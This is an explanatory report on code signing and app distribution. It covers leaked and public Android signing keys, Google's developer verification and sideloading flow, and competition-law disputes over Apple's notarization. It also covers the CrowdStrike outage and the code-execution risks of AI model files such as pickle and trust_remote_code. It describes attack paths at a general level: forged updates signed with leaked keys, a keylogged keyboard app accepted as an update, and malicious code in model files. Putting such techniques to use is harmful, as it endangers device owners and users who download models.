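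Neither document mentions the 2022 leak, but the rules would stop the simplest use of such a key, signing a new app and requesting system access. They do less against malicious updates. The code for the permission rule, which Zhang describes in *Add signature permission allowlist*, exempts preinstalled apps. An update to one of them can keep any system permission the original requested and needs the allow list only for additional ones, so someone with the key could still replace a preinstalled app with malware that inherits its permissions. The list also identifies apps by package name, so an attacker could presumably give malware the name of a listed app.

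Some legitimate companies depended on the old behaviour. 42Gears, which sells software for managing company phones, warned customers that some features might fail on Android 15 until phone makers listed its app, and recommended postponing the upgrade.

### Phones that ship with public test keys

Android's source code includes a set of test keys, with their private halves, so that developers can build and try out the system. Because these keys are public, an attacker can use them without having to steal them. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Sign builds for release*, the build process signs every app with the test keys by default. Before releasing a phone, the maker has to run a separate script that replaces them with its own.

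If a maker skips this step, anyone can download the test platform key, sign an app with it and get system privileges on that maker's phones. A notice in the Android Open Source Project's code warns that using the test keys in a public release would "open a major security hole".

Two older studies show how widely people used these keys anyway. *FirmwareDroid* (2021) found the public platform certificate on 108,983 preinstalled apps, 12% of those in its collection of Android firmware. That is a share of apps, not of phones in use. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) found apps signed with public test keys on 1.83 million real devices, 1.5% of its sample. Google Play does not accept such apps, so they must have come from elsewhere.

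The second figure overstates the danger. Most of the 1.83 million devices had an app signed with the general test key, and about 198,000 had one signed with the test platform key. An app signed with the test platform key has system privileges only if the phone's own system is signed with the same key, and the study did not count such phones. On other phones it is an ordinary app, although anyone can sign a malicious update for it.

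A newer form of the mistake involves modules, parts of the system that Google made separately replaceable in Android 10. Each module file needs two signatures, but the script's standard settings replace only the five main test keys. A phone maker that doesn't separately specify new keys for modules can re-sign everything else correctly and still ship a module signed with a publicly available test key. NVD's *CVE-2023-45779* describes the result as a flaw that could allow a malicious update to system components without any action by the user. The phone maker Fairphone announced a fix in January 2024.

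The problem persisted in the most recent study. In *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted the preinstalled apps from 11 phone models and compared their certificates with keys anyone could find online. Six brands, including Google's own Pixel, had system components signed with public test keys. The affected components included a Pixel package related to ultra-wideband radio, Vivo's Bluetooth app and several of Meizu's networking components.

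The paper warns that any app signed with a platform certificate can inherit the system's permissions. This is true of the main platform key, but the keys the researchers found belong to individual components, so an attacker could do at most what that component can do. The researchers did not try to attack any of these components. Their total of 252 preinstalled apps with compromised keys is hard to check, since the paper's main tables list only 50, even counting each maker's copy separately.

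### Keys and passwords on GitHub

Meng and colleagues also searched public code on GitHub every month from April 2023 to August 2024. They found 56,510 files containing signing keys, and for 82.5% of these the password was in the same project. Removing duplicates left 5,673 files that anyone could open. The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456".

Most of these keys probably belong to hobby projects, but nine had signed apps in public app stores. One belonged to the Chinese internet company Baidu, and its apps came preinstalled on phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor, usually with system or privileged status. A supplier can therefore expose phone makers even if they protect their own keys perfectly.

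To test the danger, the researchers took Baidu's keyboard app, added code that records what the user types, gave it a higher version number and signed it with the leaked key. The test phone accepted it as an update. An attacker would still have to get the forged app to the victim, and an app store with its own checks might block the app.

Signing keys can leak without a break-in, though none of this shows how the 2022 platform keys got out. Google's documentation says that some phone makers keep their private keys alongside their source code, encrypted with a strong passphrase, while others use a computer with no network connection. Keys stored with the source code are only as safe as the passphrase, because a developer who copies the project to a public site by mistake also publishes the encrypted key.

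## Google's identity requirement for Android developers

For most of Android's history, anyone could offer an app to the public without telling Google who they were. In August 2025, Google's *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register every app before users could install it on a certified phone, which is one that ships with Google's services and Play Protect. Certified phones make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, cited in *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026).

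Under this requirement, Google checks who the developer is but doesn't check what the app does. Frey compares the rule to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Apple scans a Mac app for malware before notarizing it, but a developer can register an Android app without a scan. Play Protect still scans apps on the phone.

### How a phone recognises a registered app

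Suppose a developer offers a bird-watching app on her own website. Android identifies the app by its package name, org.example.birds.

1. **Identity.** She opens an account, pays $25 and sends Google documents that prove who she is. A company also needs a verified website and a D-U-N-S number, a free business identifier that can take 28 days to arrive.
2. **Registration.** She gives Google the package name and an APK signed with her private key. Google's *Android developer verification*, a guide for developers, explains that this proves the app is hers. The key itself stays with her.
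3. **Check.** A user downloads the app and opens the file. Before installing it, Android asks a system service called Android Developer Verifier whether Google has a record of that package name with that signing key.
4. **Lookup.** The service first consults a stored list of popular apps. Hers is not on it, so the phone asks Google's servers. An app store can avoid this delay by supplying a signed token that answers the question in advance.
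5. **Result.** If the record exists, the installation continues as usual. If it doesn't, the phone refuses the normal installation.

Android Authority's *We finally know how Android's new app verification rules will actually work* (2025) uses a Google video to describe steps 3 and 4. It adds that a phone without an internet connection may be unable to install less popular apps.

If a forger adds malware to the bird-watching app and signs it with his own key, the check fails because his key does not match the one Google has on record for that package name. He can avoid this by registering the copy as org.example.birds2 under his own verified account. Google told developers that it would not restrict the names and icons they use or publish their identities, so the user would see a familiar icon and have no developer's name to check it against. Forsythe (2025) wrote in *Let's talk security*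 that Google wants to make sure a downloaded app is "truly from the developer it claims to be published from", but the check establishes this only for the package name, which few users see.

The identity requirement lets Google act against a person. If it catches a developer distributing malware, it can block all of that developer's apps for a time, even if the developer had sold or lent the account to someone else.

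### A narrower start than Google first planned

Google opened registration to all developers on 30 March 2026 and announced that enforcement would begin on 30 September. It originally planned to apply the rule from September to every app installed on certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. In June, it limited the first phase to installations from seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store, and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi (Forsythe, *Android developer verification*, 2026). Forsythe added in July that Google would remove unregistered apps from Google Play worldwide.

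The first phase took effect on 30 September but, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, does not apply to apps from other stores or to those that users download directly. This is a large gap, because Google's main example of the danger involves a direct download. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2025) describes a common scam in Southeast Asia in which a caller claims that the victim's bank account is at risk and talks the victim into sideloading a "verification app". The app is malware that reads the victim's notifications, including the codes the bank sends to confirm a login, and the caller uses these codes to empty the account.

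The worldwide extension is due to begin in January 2027 with the same seven stores, then expand over several months to every installation source, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source*. Webmasto's *Android'de APK yükleme kuralları Ocak'ta değişiyor, doğrulanmamış uygulamalar için 24 saat beklenecek*, a Turkish report, dates Google's announcement to 19 November 2026 and says it includes no schedule for individual countries. UA.News' *Google to begin verifying Android app developers worldwide in January 2027*, citing Ars Technica, says Google expects the system to be fully operational by 1 March. Google's overview page gives only the year.

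Google can apply the rule to old phones because it delivers the check through its own services, without an Android update. The oldest version covered is Android 7 according to Google's overview and FAQ, but Android 8 according to *Learn about Android developer verification*, a Google help page for users.

### Ways to install an unregistered app

Developers can still install any app with Android Debug Bridge (adb), a tool that sends apps from a computer to a phone, typically over a cable. Companies can install unregistered apps on phones they manage, because Google considers their IT staff responsible for vetting those apps. Google also exempts developers in countries under sanctions, so the requirement doesn't protect their users.

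Students and hobbyists can open a "limited distribution" account without paying a fee or showing government ID. These accounts launched in August 2026 with a cap of 20 devices, which Google has since raised to 50. The developer has to authorise each device individually. This works for sharing an app with family, but not for offering it to strangers on a website.

Everyone else has to use the "advanced flow", which Google began rolling out in August, as Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reported. It is a one-time procedure on the user's phone. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, a post from March, explains what each step is for:

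| Step | What it is meant to interrupt |
|---|---|
| Turn on developer mode in the settings | A scammer who gets the victim to dismiss a protection with one tap |
| Confirm that nobody is coaching you | A caller who talks the victim through the settings |
| Restart the phone and unlock it again | A phone call in progress, or remote access that lets the scammer watch the screen |
| Wait one day, then confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN | The false urgency that keeps the victim from thinking or asking for help |
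| Choose to allow unregistered apps for 7 days or indefinitely | No particular tactic, but a warning still appears before each such app |

In the bank scam, a victim who gets the call on Monday morning could not install the malware until Tuesday. The restart ends the call, and the victim has a day to phone the bank. The coaching question is probably the weakest step, since a scammer can tell the victim how to answer it. The scammer can also call back on Tuesday, though some victims will have seen through the story by then. Forsythe reports no trial of the flow. He cites a survey in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion, but those figures cover scams in general, not only those involving a malicious app.

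Both options in the last step have a drawback. If a user allows unregistered apps indefinitely, a scammer who calls a year later only has to get her past the final warning. If she allows them for seven days, the setting then turns off and the phone blocks updates to unregistered apps. A legitimate app would miss security fixes until she turned the setting on again or used adb.

### Fifty times, then ninety times

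Frey justified the rule in August 2025 with an analysis that found "over 50 times more malware" from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Forsythe (2026) raised the figure to "over 90 times" in *Android developer verification*, the March 2026 post that opened registration. Google doesn't explain in either post how it measured this.

The ratio depends heavily on how malware is counted. Suppose Google Play has 2 million apps, 1,000 of them malicious, while 5 million app files circulate elsewhere, 50,000 of them malicious. Sideloaded sources then have 50 times as many malicious apps. But 1% of their files are malicious, compared with 0.05% on Google Play, which is a ratio of 20. Counting infected phones would give a third ratio, because one malicious app may reach ten people and another a million. File counts also rise when attackers make many variants of one program, as they did with Windows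 drivers. The increase from 50 to 90 could therefore reflect more sideloaded malware, less malware on Google Play or a different way of counting.

Google's Android security report for 2018 used a clearer measure. Potentially harmful apps had affected 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Google Play. Devices that also installed apps from elsewhere were affected eight times as often, a rate of about 0.64%, or one device in 156. The figure is old and does not contradict the newer ones, which may count something else, but it better shows the risk to an individual user.

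Even a well-measured ratio would not isolate the effect of identity checks, because Google also reviews apps before they appear on Google Play. The most relevant evidence would be how much malware on Google Play fell after Google introduced developer verification there in 2023. Frey writes that Google has "seen firsthand" how much verification helps, but gives no numbers. Verification has not kept malware out of Google Play. Android Authority argues that hundreds of malicious apps still get past the store's protections each year and reach millions of users.

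Google's reasoning for requiring verification is stronger than its statistics. Without verification, a scammer whose app Google has blocked can release another within minutes, which Forsythe calls "an endless game of whack-a-mole". If Google can block everything registered to one person, the scammer needs a new identity as well as a new app. In 2025 Google blocked 266 million risky installation attempts involving 872,000 different apps, or about 305 per app, which fits Forsythe's description of attackers who constantly replace their apps.

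How much this costs the scammer depends on the price of an identity. Malware authors already try to buy developer accounts, and some submit false documents. Google says it has trained staff and undisclosed techniques to detect them. Certificate authorities also check identities, yet Group-IB found sellers offering Windows certificates in the names of fake or impersonated companies. Verification will probably hurt low-budget, high-volume scammers more than organised groups that can pay for identities. A scammer with a bought account would also avoid the advanced flow, because the phone would treat his app as registered.

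### What the other 1% contains

Registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide, according to Google's November figure. A few very popular apps make up a large share of installs, so thousands of small apps could still be unregistered. Out of a billion installs, they could account for up to 10 million. The figure also combines installs from Google Play with those from outside it. In June, Forsythe wrote that registration covered nearly all installs on Google Play but only "a large majority" of the others.

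The remainder presumably includes open-source apps, hobby projects, private tools and apps whose authors want to stay anonymous. It also includes most of the malware that Google hopes to stop, since few scammers will have registered yet. The 99% figure supports Google's claim that most users will notice no change. Google has not published a breakdown of the rest, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much malware the rule will block or how many honest developers it will exclude.

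### F-Droid's problem with signing keys

F-Droid warned in September 2025 that the rule "will end the F-Droid project", Android Authority reported. F-Droid objects partly because of how it builds and signs apps. Volunteers submit source code, and F-Droid builds the apps and signs many of them with its own keys. The author may publish the same app elsewhere with a different key, so two versions can share one package name.

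Google gives preference for an app's name to whoever signed the version with the most known installs. If 10,000 people have F-Droid's copy of an app and 4,000 have the author's, F-Droid would in effect own the name, and the author would have to rename the app to distribute it elsewhere. F-Droid refuses to take over developers' apps this way and says it can't force volunteers to register.

Google has since partly accommodated such cases. A developer can register several keys for one package name, and a developer whose key isn't eligible can request a review that may let more than one developer use the name. Google has also published a guide to registering apps from open-source collections. These measures help authors who are willing to identify themselves, but users will still need the advanced flow or adb to install F-Droid apps whose authors are unwilling or can't be reached.

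### Anonymity, cost and control

Some developers have good reasons to hide their names, such as those who write privacy tools under repressive governments. A coalition of civil rights and open-source groups argued in an open letter that a central database of developers could expose those developers to surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Fight over developer ID verification reshapes Android debate*. Google accepts that some developers have legitimate reasons for anonymity and has promised not to publish their information. But Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* states that Google will not change how it handles government requests, so a government may still be able to obtain a developer's name through legal process. Google suggests either a limited account, which is little use for an app meant for thousands of people, or the advanced flow, which every user would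 have to complete.

The fee and the time it takes to register are weaker objections. The $25 fee is a quarter of what Apple charges Mac developers each year, and Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes. The fee may still put off volunteers who earn nothing from their apps, and Google has acknowledged that it needs to support more forms of payment for developers around the world.

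The most serious objection, raised in the open letter, is that Google could "disable any app" across Android for any reason. Google could already block an app that Play Protect had identified as malware, but other apps installed normally. Under the new rule, a phone refuses an app unless Google has its developer on record. Android Authority found that Android's code includes "developer blocked" as a reason for failure. Google says it wants only to stop harmful apps, and Brazil's banking federation and ministries in Indonesia and Thailand have supported the rule. But the same mechanism would work against any developer, and a government could order Google to use it to block an app.

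In July 2026 F-Droid went further and called the verifier service a "virus", arguing that it runs with full privileges and that users can't disable or remove it. IlSoftware.it's *Android Developer Verification* treats this as a political accusation rather than a technical one. That seems right, since F-Droid doesn't show that the service steals anything. F-Droid also asked what data the service sends during a check. When a phone looks up an uncommon app, Google presumably learns that someone is installing it, much as Apple's certificate queries revealed which developers' apps people were opening.

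Keep Android Open's campaign page *Your phone is about to stop being yours* claims that the rule has "no opt-out", which is wrong now that the advanced flow exists. Its criticism of Google's control over that flow is stronger. The flow runs through Google Play Services, so Google can change or remove it without updating Android or asking the phone's owner. So far Google has mostly loosened the rule, but it could tighten it again just as easily. Google's early guide described only a message that the phone had blocked the installation, and the advanced flow, the narrower first phase and the 50-device cap all came later.

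## Signing requirements under competition law

A phone maker that refuses to run unapproved code can block competitors as well as malware. Apple and Google decide which apps may run, and they also sell their own apps and take a commission on other developers' sales. When either company rejects a rival's software on security grounds, outsiders can't easily tell whether it acted to protect users or its own income.

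Competition authorities generally accept that platforms may check software. The disputes are about how much checking security requires and who has to prove it.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on designated gatekeepers, and the European Commission designated Apple as one in September 2023. On 8 July 2026 an EU court rejected Apple's challenge to the designations of iOS and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026).

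Article 6(4) of the Act, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, requires a designated gatekeeper to "allow and technically enable" the installation and effective use of other companies' apps and app stores. Users must also be able to get these without going through the gatekeeper's own store. The article then makes room for two kinds of security measure:

- **Integrity.** The gatekeeper may take measures to ensure that other companies' apps and stores do not endanger the integrity of the hardware or operating system.
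- **User protection.** It may also apply measures and settings, "other than default settings", that enable users to protect their own security.

Both kinds must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper has to justify them.

If Apple offered a setting that limited a child's phone to the App Store, it would fit the second exception because a parent would have to turn it on. Apple's check on iPhone apps applies to everyone and can't be turned off, so Apple presumably has to rely on the first exception and show that the check protects the device's integrity.

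Article 6(4) does not include the words "free of charge", which appear in several neighbouring provisions. A fee for using other stores is therefore not automatically illegal, though a high enough fee could arguably prevent "effective use" of them.

### How Apple checks apps from other stores

In January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU, but that it would notarize every app they offered. MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024) likened the process to notarization on the Mac. It is considerably stricter. According to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, it works like this:

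1. The developer submits the app to Apple and selects the option for distribution outside the App Store.
2. Apple examines the app with automated checks and human reviewers.
3. Apple encrypts and signs the app.
4. The developer offers it through another store or on its own website. Apple must have authorised the store or the website.
5. During installation, the iPhone checks that nobody has tampered with the app and that the installation began at an authorised store or website.
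6. If Apple later finds known malware in the app, it stops the app from opening and blocks new installations.

Apple has five criteria. The app must describe itself, its developer and its costs accurately. It must work without serious bugs, and it may not promote physical harm. It may not spread malware, download executable code or prompt users to lower their security. It may not collect private data without the user's knowledge. Apps in the App Store must also follow Apple's rules on content and commerce.

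| | Notarization on the Mac | Notarization on the iPhone in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | An automated service | An automated service and people |
| Main subject | Malware and signing problems | Accuracy, functionality, safety, security and privacy |
| Signature on the finished app | The developer's | Apple's |
| Where users can get the app | Anywhere | Stores and websites that Apple has authorised |
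| User override | In System Settings | None |

### Disputed refusals

Human reviewers can catch a scam that a malware scan would miss, but they can also make mistakes. In *iOS Notarization’s Human Review*, a post on a software developer's blog, Tsai quotes a complaint about Clip, a clipboard manager that Apple refused to notarize because it supposedly needed push notifications to function. Clip's developer replied that the notifications were optional and that reviewers had no accurate way to detect such a requirement anyway.

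Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had a more serious dispute with Apple. In early 2024 Apple closed the developer account that Epic needed to launch its iPhone app store, then restored it within days after the European Commission asked questions. In July Epic reported that Apple had twice refused to notarize the store, partly because its "Install" button looked too much like the App Store's "Get" button. Apple approved the store soon afterwards.

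Neither refusal was about malware. The Epic case is more troubling because Apple delayed a direct competitor over the design of a button. Still, two disputes are not enough to show how often Apple wrongly refuses apps.

### Fees, and who may open a store

Apple originally charged developers on its new EU terms a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each first annual install above one million, even if the app came from another store. On 18 August 2026 Apple (2026) announced that it would replace the fee with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps distributed outside the App Store. The change took effect on 1 October. The previous summer, Apple had given the date as 1 January 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Apple's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*.

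Suppose a large company offers a game through a rival store and has 5 million first annual installs in the EU. Under the old fee, it paid €0.50 on 4 million of them, or €2 million a year. Under the new fee, it pays €1 million if the game earns €20 million and €3 million if the game earns €60 million. The two fees are equal when the game earns €40 million.

The new system therefore favours popular apps that earn little per user. The head of Aptoide, a rival store, said in Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) that removing the old fee could make competition fairer between developers with different business models.

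Apple also decides who may run an app store. The British free-speech charity ARTICLE 19 and the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte made its conditions a main target of their formal complaint to the Commission, *Apple's Business Terms Restrict the Ability of Business and End Users* (2025). At the time, a company needed either a €1 million letter of credit from a bank, or two years' good standing with Apple and an app with more than a million EU installs in the previous year. The complaint estimates that banks commonly charge 0.25% to 2% a year for such a letter, or €2,500 to €20,000, and they may also require collateral.

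Since October 2026 a company has been able to qualify in other ways, such as venture funding, an audit by a licensed accountant or a moderate credit score. Nonprofits can qualify too. These conditions test whether a company is established and solvent, which may discourage fraudsters, but they do not assess the code the company will distribute.

### Does the iPhone need so strict a check?

ARTICLE 19 and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argue that Apple's own products show that security doesn't require Apple to review every app. Apple markets the Mac as secure although users can install software from anywhere, and it lets companies distribute in-house iPhone apps without review.

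The Mac comparison is fairly strong, even though Gatekeeper makes installation less "unfettered" than the complaint claims. On the Mac, Apple evidently accepts an automated check that the owner can override. Apple could answer that phones are more attractive targets or that their owners are less experienced, but it would need evidence.

The comparison with in-house apps is weaker because software pirates and spyware makers have used enterprise certificates to reach the public. Apple could cite this misuse as evidence of the risks of distributing apps without review.

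The complaint also objects to Apple encrypting and re-signing apps. Some open-source developers publish their code so that anyone can build the app and compare it with the version users receive. Apple's changes prevent this comparison, so users have to trust that Apple delivered what the developer submitted, just as they have to trust Google when it holds an Android developer's key.

The complaint proposes instead that developers create their own certificates, sign their own apps and install them through documented interfaces. This resembles Android before Google's identity requirement and would have the same weakness, because the signature would not identify the developer.

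Central control makes it easier to respond to malware. Apple argues that web distribution has no store operator behind it, so a bad actor could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. If every app carries Apple's signature, Apple can block a malicious one on all iPhones. *Cybersecurity at Risk*, a paper from the think tank ECIPE, argues that the DMA could weaken mobile security. It recommends exempting platforms from penalties when they restrict software to address imminent threats, if they have evidence of them.

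But Apple doesn't need all five criteria to be able to revoke an app. On the Mac, it can withdraw a notarization ticket without having judged whether the app's description was accurate. A regulator could therefore accept the malware scan, the record of each app and the power to block it, while rejecting the human review of buttons and notifications. Apple would then catch fewer scams before release, because a fraudulent investment app may contain no malicious code.

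### What the Commission has decided

The European Commission has not ruled on whether iOS notarization is lawful. At a public workshop in March 2024, its officials reportedly told Apple that protecting users was the government's job, so Apple could not notarize apps for that purpose. *EU Says Apple Isn’t Allowed to Protect iPhone Users from Malware* (iDrop News) bases this account on social media posts by a lawyer who followed the workshop, so it is weak evidence of the Commission's position.

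In June 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into Apple's business terms. According to ARTICLE 19 and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, it expressly left open the possibility of investigating notarization later.

Their complaint also draws on a Commission decision from March 2025 about how other companies' products connect to iPhones. They say the Commission linked "integrity" to the absence of manipulation that the user has not authorised, and rejected broader justifications based on privacy, safety or trust. If the same meaning applies to Article 6(4), Apple could probably defend its check for malware that tampers with iOS, but it would have more difficulty defending its rules on accurate descriptions or physical harm.

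On this reading, the rule protects a phone only against changes its owner hasn't authorised. That would do little for the victim in the bank scam that Google describes, who authorises the malware's installation because a caller has deceived her.

Wolters Kluwer reports that at a workshop in June 2025, Apple accused the Commission of interpreting the law creatively and imposing measures without consulting cybersecurity experts. ARTICLE 19 and Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte note that Apple's 2025 compliance summary described notarization as a "baseline level of review" that reduces the risks of other app stores, but did not show why each requirement was necessary.

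The Commission's €500 million fine of April 2025 applied Article 5(4), which covers developers' freedom to tell users about offers elsewhere, and did not concern notarization (European Commission, *Case DMA.100109*, 2025, title page). The decision is still relevant to how the Commission weighs evidence. According to the complaint, the Commission examined whether Apple had shown that less far-reaching measures could not achieve its aims, and found a commission of 10% to 17% disproportionate.

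Apple says its August 2026 terms resolve its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the terms and highlighted their lower fees and easier conditions for opening a store, according to ABC Color's *La CE da la bienvenida a las nuevas condiciones de Apple* (2026). Xinhua reports that the Commission said it would monitor how Apple implements them. Apple kept notarization for every app, so the Commission has tolerated the check so far, but it has not published a finding that the check is strictly necessary.

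### Epic v. Apple

An American court examined the security argument in more detail after Epic sued Apple in 2020 over its control of iPhone apps and payments. Epic proposed that Apple notarize iPhone apps, as it does Mac apps, and let users get them outside the App Store. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware.

In 2021 the judge suspected Federighi of exaggerating, because he seemed to have first expressed this opinion at the trial. But she accepted that human review helps protect users against scams and other threats that an automated scan can miss. She let Apple keep its restrictions on distribution, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Epic had not proved that its alternative would be about as effective without costing much more.

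The burden of proof explains much of the difference between the United States and Europe. In the American case, Epic had to show that a less restrictive check would work, while under the DMA, Apple has to justify its existing check. The same incomplete evidence about malware can therefore favour Apple in the United States and its critics in Europe.

Apple's later system in the EU is close to what Epic had proposed but adds human review. Comparing fraud and malware on European and American iPhones could now provide evidence that the court didn't have.

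The remaining dispute in the case is about payments. Apple had to let developers link to other ways to pay, and a judge later held the company in contempt over how it complied. According to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026), the Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Epic v. Google

Epic also sued Google in 2020, and this time it won. In 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. Jurors don't write reasons, so the verdict doesn't show exactly how they judged Google's security arguments.

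In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play in the United States and give them access to Play's catalogue of apps. His order allows Google to take reasonable security measures. If someone challenges a measure, Google has to prove it is strictly necessary and narrowly tailored, which is close to the test in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

In November 2025, Epic and Google proposed replacing this remedy. Thubron's *Google and Epic Games reach settlement in long-running Play Store antitrust case* describes the terms, which would apply worldwide until June 2032. Google would register other stores, and users could install a registered store with one click after reading neutral wording instead of a security warning. Nancy Rose, an economist advising the court, doubted that the settlement would help rivals overcome Google's advantage quickly enough,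 according to an article quoted in Tsai's *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (2026).

In July 2026, the companies withdrew their motion to change the court's order. They did not cancel the settlement, contrary to the title of Tsai's post, and MacRumors corrected its own report to make this clear. Google now has one programme for the United States and plans another for other countries.

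Google began carrying rival stores on 22 July. PocketGamer.biz's *Google and Epic withdraw settlement as Play Store overhaul moves ahead* lists some of the conditions. A store has to pay $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews, accept eligible outside developers and keep malware below 1% of attempted installs. This limit seems generous, since a store with 2 million attempted installs could have almost 20,000 that involve malware and still qualify. But Google's approach is less restrictive than Apple's, because Google can judge a store by its results without approving each app.

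The rival stores were hard to find at first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* that, at a hearing on 13 August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got results for physical shops, including Walmart. Users who found a rival store had to press "View" before they could press "Install", a step that ordinary apps don't require. Donato described one banner as "friction… that has no purpose whatsoever" and gave Google a week to fix such problems.

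The ruling doesn't settle how much friction Google may add for safety, because a security warning has a purpose. That question matters for Google's new identity requirement, which makes people wait a day before installing an unregistered app. F-Droid has urged competition authorities to scrutinise the requirement, but this is not a formal complaint. Android is also subject to the DMA. Because the requirement applies to every user by default, Google would probably need to defend it in the EU as protecting the device's integrity. The option to override it would help Google's case, since Apple offers no equivalent on the iPhone.

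### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's smartphone act, in full effect since 18 December 2025, also requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores. Its exceptions explicitly include cybersecurity, privacy and the protection of minors, provided the company could not easily achieve the same aim in a less restrictive way. Apple therefore has a clearer legal basis in Japan for checks that protect the user and not just the device. It notarizes apps from other stores there too, but it lets developers distribute iPhone apps from their own websites only in the EU.

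The United Kingdom has moved more slowly. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which lets the authority impose rules on them. The designation was not a finding that either company had broken the law, and it did not require them to accept other app stores.

### Microsoft's undertaking and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows PCs. CrowdStrike's software includes a kernel driver, and an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine. Microsoft had signed the driver, but a data file that the driver read triggered the fault. CrowdStrike could update that file without submitting a new driver to Microsoft.

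A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft could not close off Windows as Apple does with its systems, because of an understanding it reached with the European Commission after a complaint. In this undertaking, published in 2009, Microsoft promised that other companies' security products could use the same Windows interfaces as its own. Without such a promise, Microsoft could have reserved the best access for its own antivirus software and called this a security measure.

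The undertaking makes it harder for Microsoft to exclude competitors from the kernel but doesn't guarantee them kernel access. It requires equal treatment, so Microsoft could move its own security software out of the kernel and offer everyone the same interfaces outside it. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats within competition law, and that Microsoft had never raised security concerns about the matter with it.

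Apple had already created interfaces on the Mac that let security products work outside the kernel. Microsoft's equivalents would have to let competitors detect and stop attacks as effectively as their drivers do. In 2025 Microsoft began testing such interfaces with selected security companies. If it eventually closes the kernel to competitors' products, the principle of equal access would require it to move its own security software out too.

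## How AI models are signed, scanned and loaded today

The CrowdStrike outage began when a signed driver read a data file. AI models are also mostly data, which a separate program, the model loader, reads into memory. But some models come with code, and some file formats allow code to run as the model loads, so downloading a model can be as risky as downloading a program.

### What a model download contains

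A typical model download is a folder. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers set during training. A configuration file describes the model's structure, and the tokenizer files specify how to split text into the units the model processes. Some folders also contain Python code.

The code is often there for a good reason. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a configuration file can describe a model built from standard parts, but a new design may need its own program. Without that program, every user would have to write the missing code. The study covers about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs.

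In Transformers, a library from the model hub Hugging Face, users allow such code by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The library then downloads the Python files and runs them with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. An attacker could copy a popular model, add code that steals passwords and upload the result as an improved version. The attacker could also hijack the original developer's account or tamper with the files on their way to the user. A signature from the original developer would let users detect the tampering, but it wouldn't protect someone who chose the attacker's copy and trusted the attacker's name.

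### Pickle files and safetensors

Weight files can run code even if the folder contains no Python files. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, saves weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, one instruction can import a function and another can run it.

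In the guide's example, someone takes a pickle file that holds a sentence and adds instructions to print a message. When the recipient loads the file, Python prints the message and then returns the sentence as usual. The added instructions could instead have sent the recipient's files to an attacker.

Hugging Face developed safetensors to avoid this problem. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of them, so it has no code to run. The format doesn't protect the rest of the model's folder, which may still contain a malicious Python file.

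Pickle remains common. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used the format in 2023. It also cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Some repositories offer the same weights in several formats, so not all of these downloads led someone to load a pickle file.

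Avoiding pickle doesn't guarantee safety either. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six previously unknown flaws in model-sharing systems that claimed to be secure, each of which let a malicious model run any code the attacker chose. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework that describes models in JSON, a plain text format. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores data rather than Python objects, but a model in that format can run arbitrary code by design. Safety depends on what the loader does with the data. The paper's survey found that security claims and terms in documentation led users to trust settings more than they should.

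### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. In June it published the tool's signature format as a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with models in any file format:

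1. **Hash.** The publisher's signing tool calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files into pieces and hash those separately.
2. **List.** The tool writes each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. **Sign.** The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, with a key that has a certificate, or through Sigstore, an open-source signing service.
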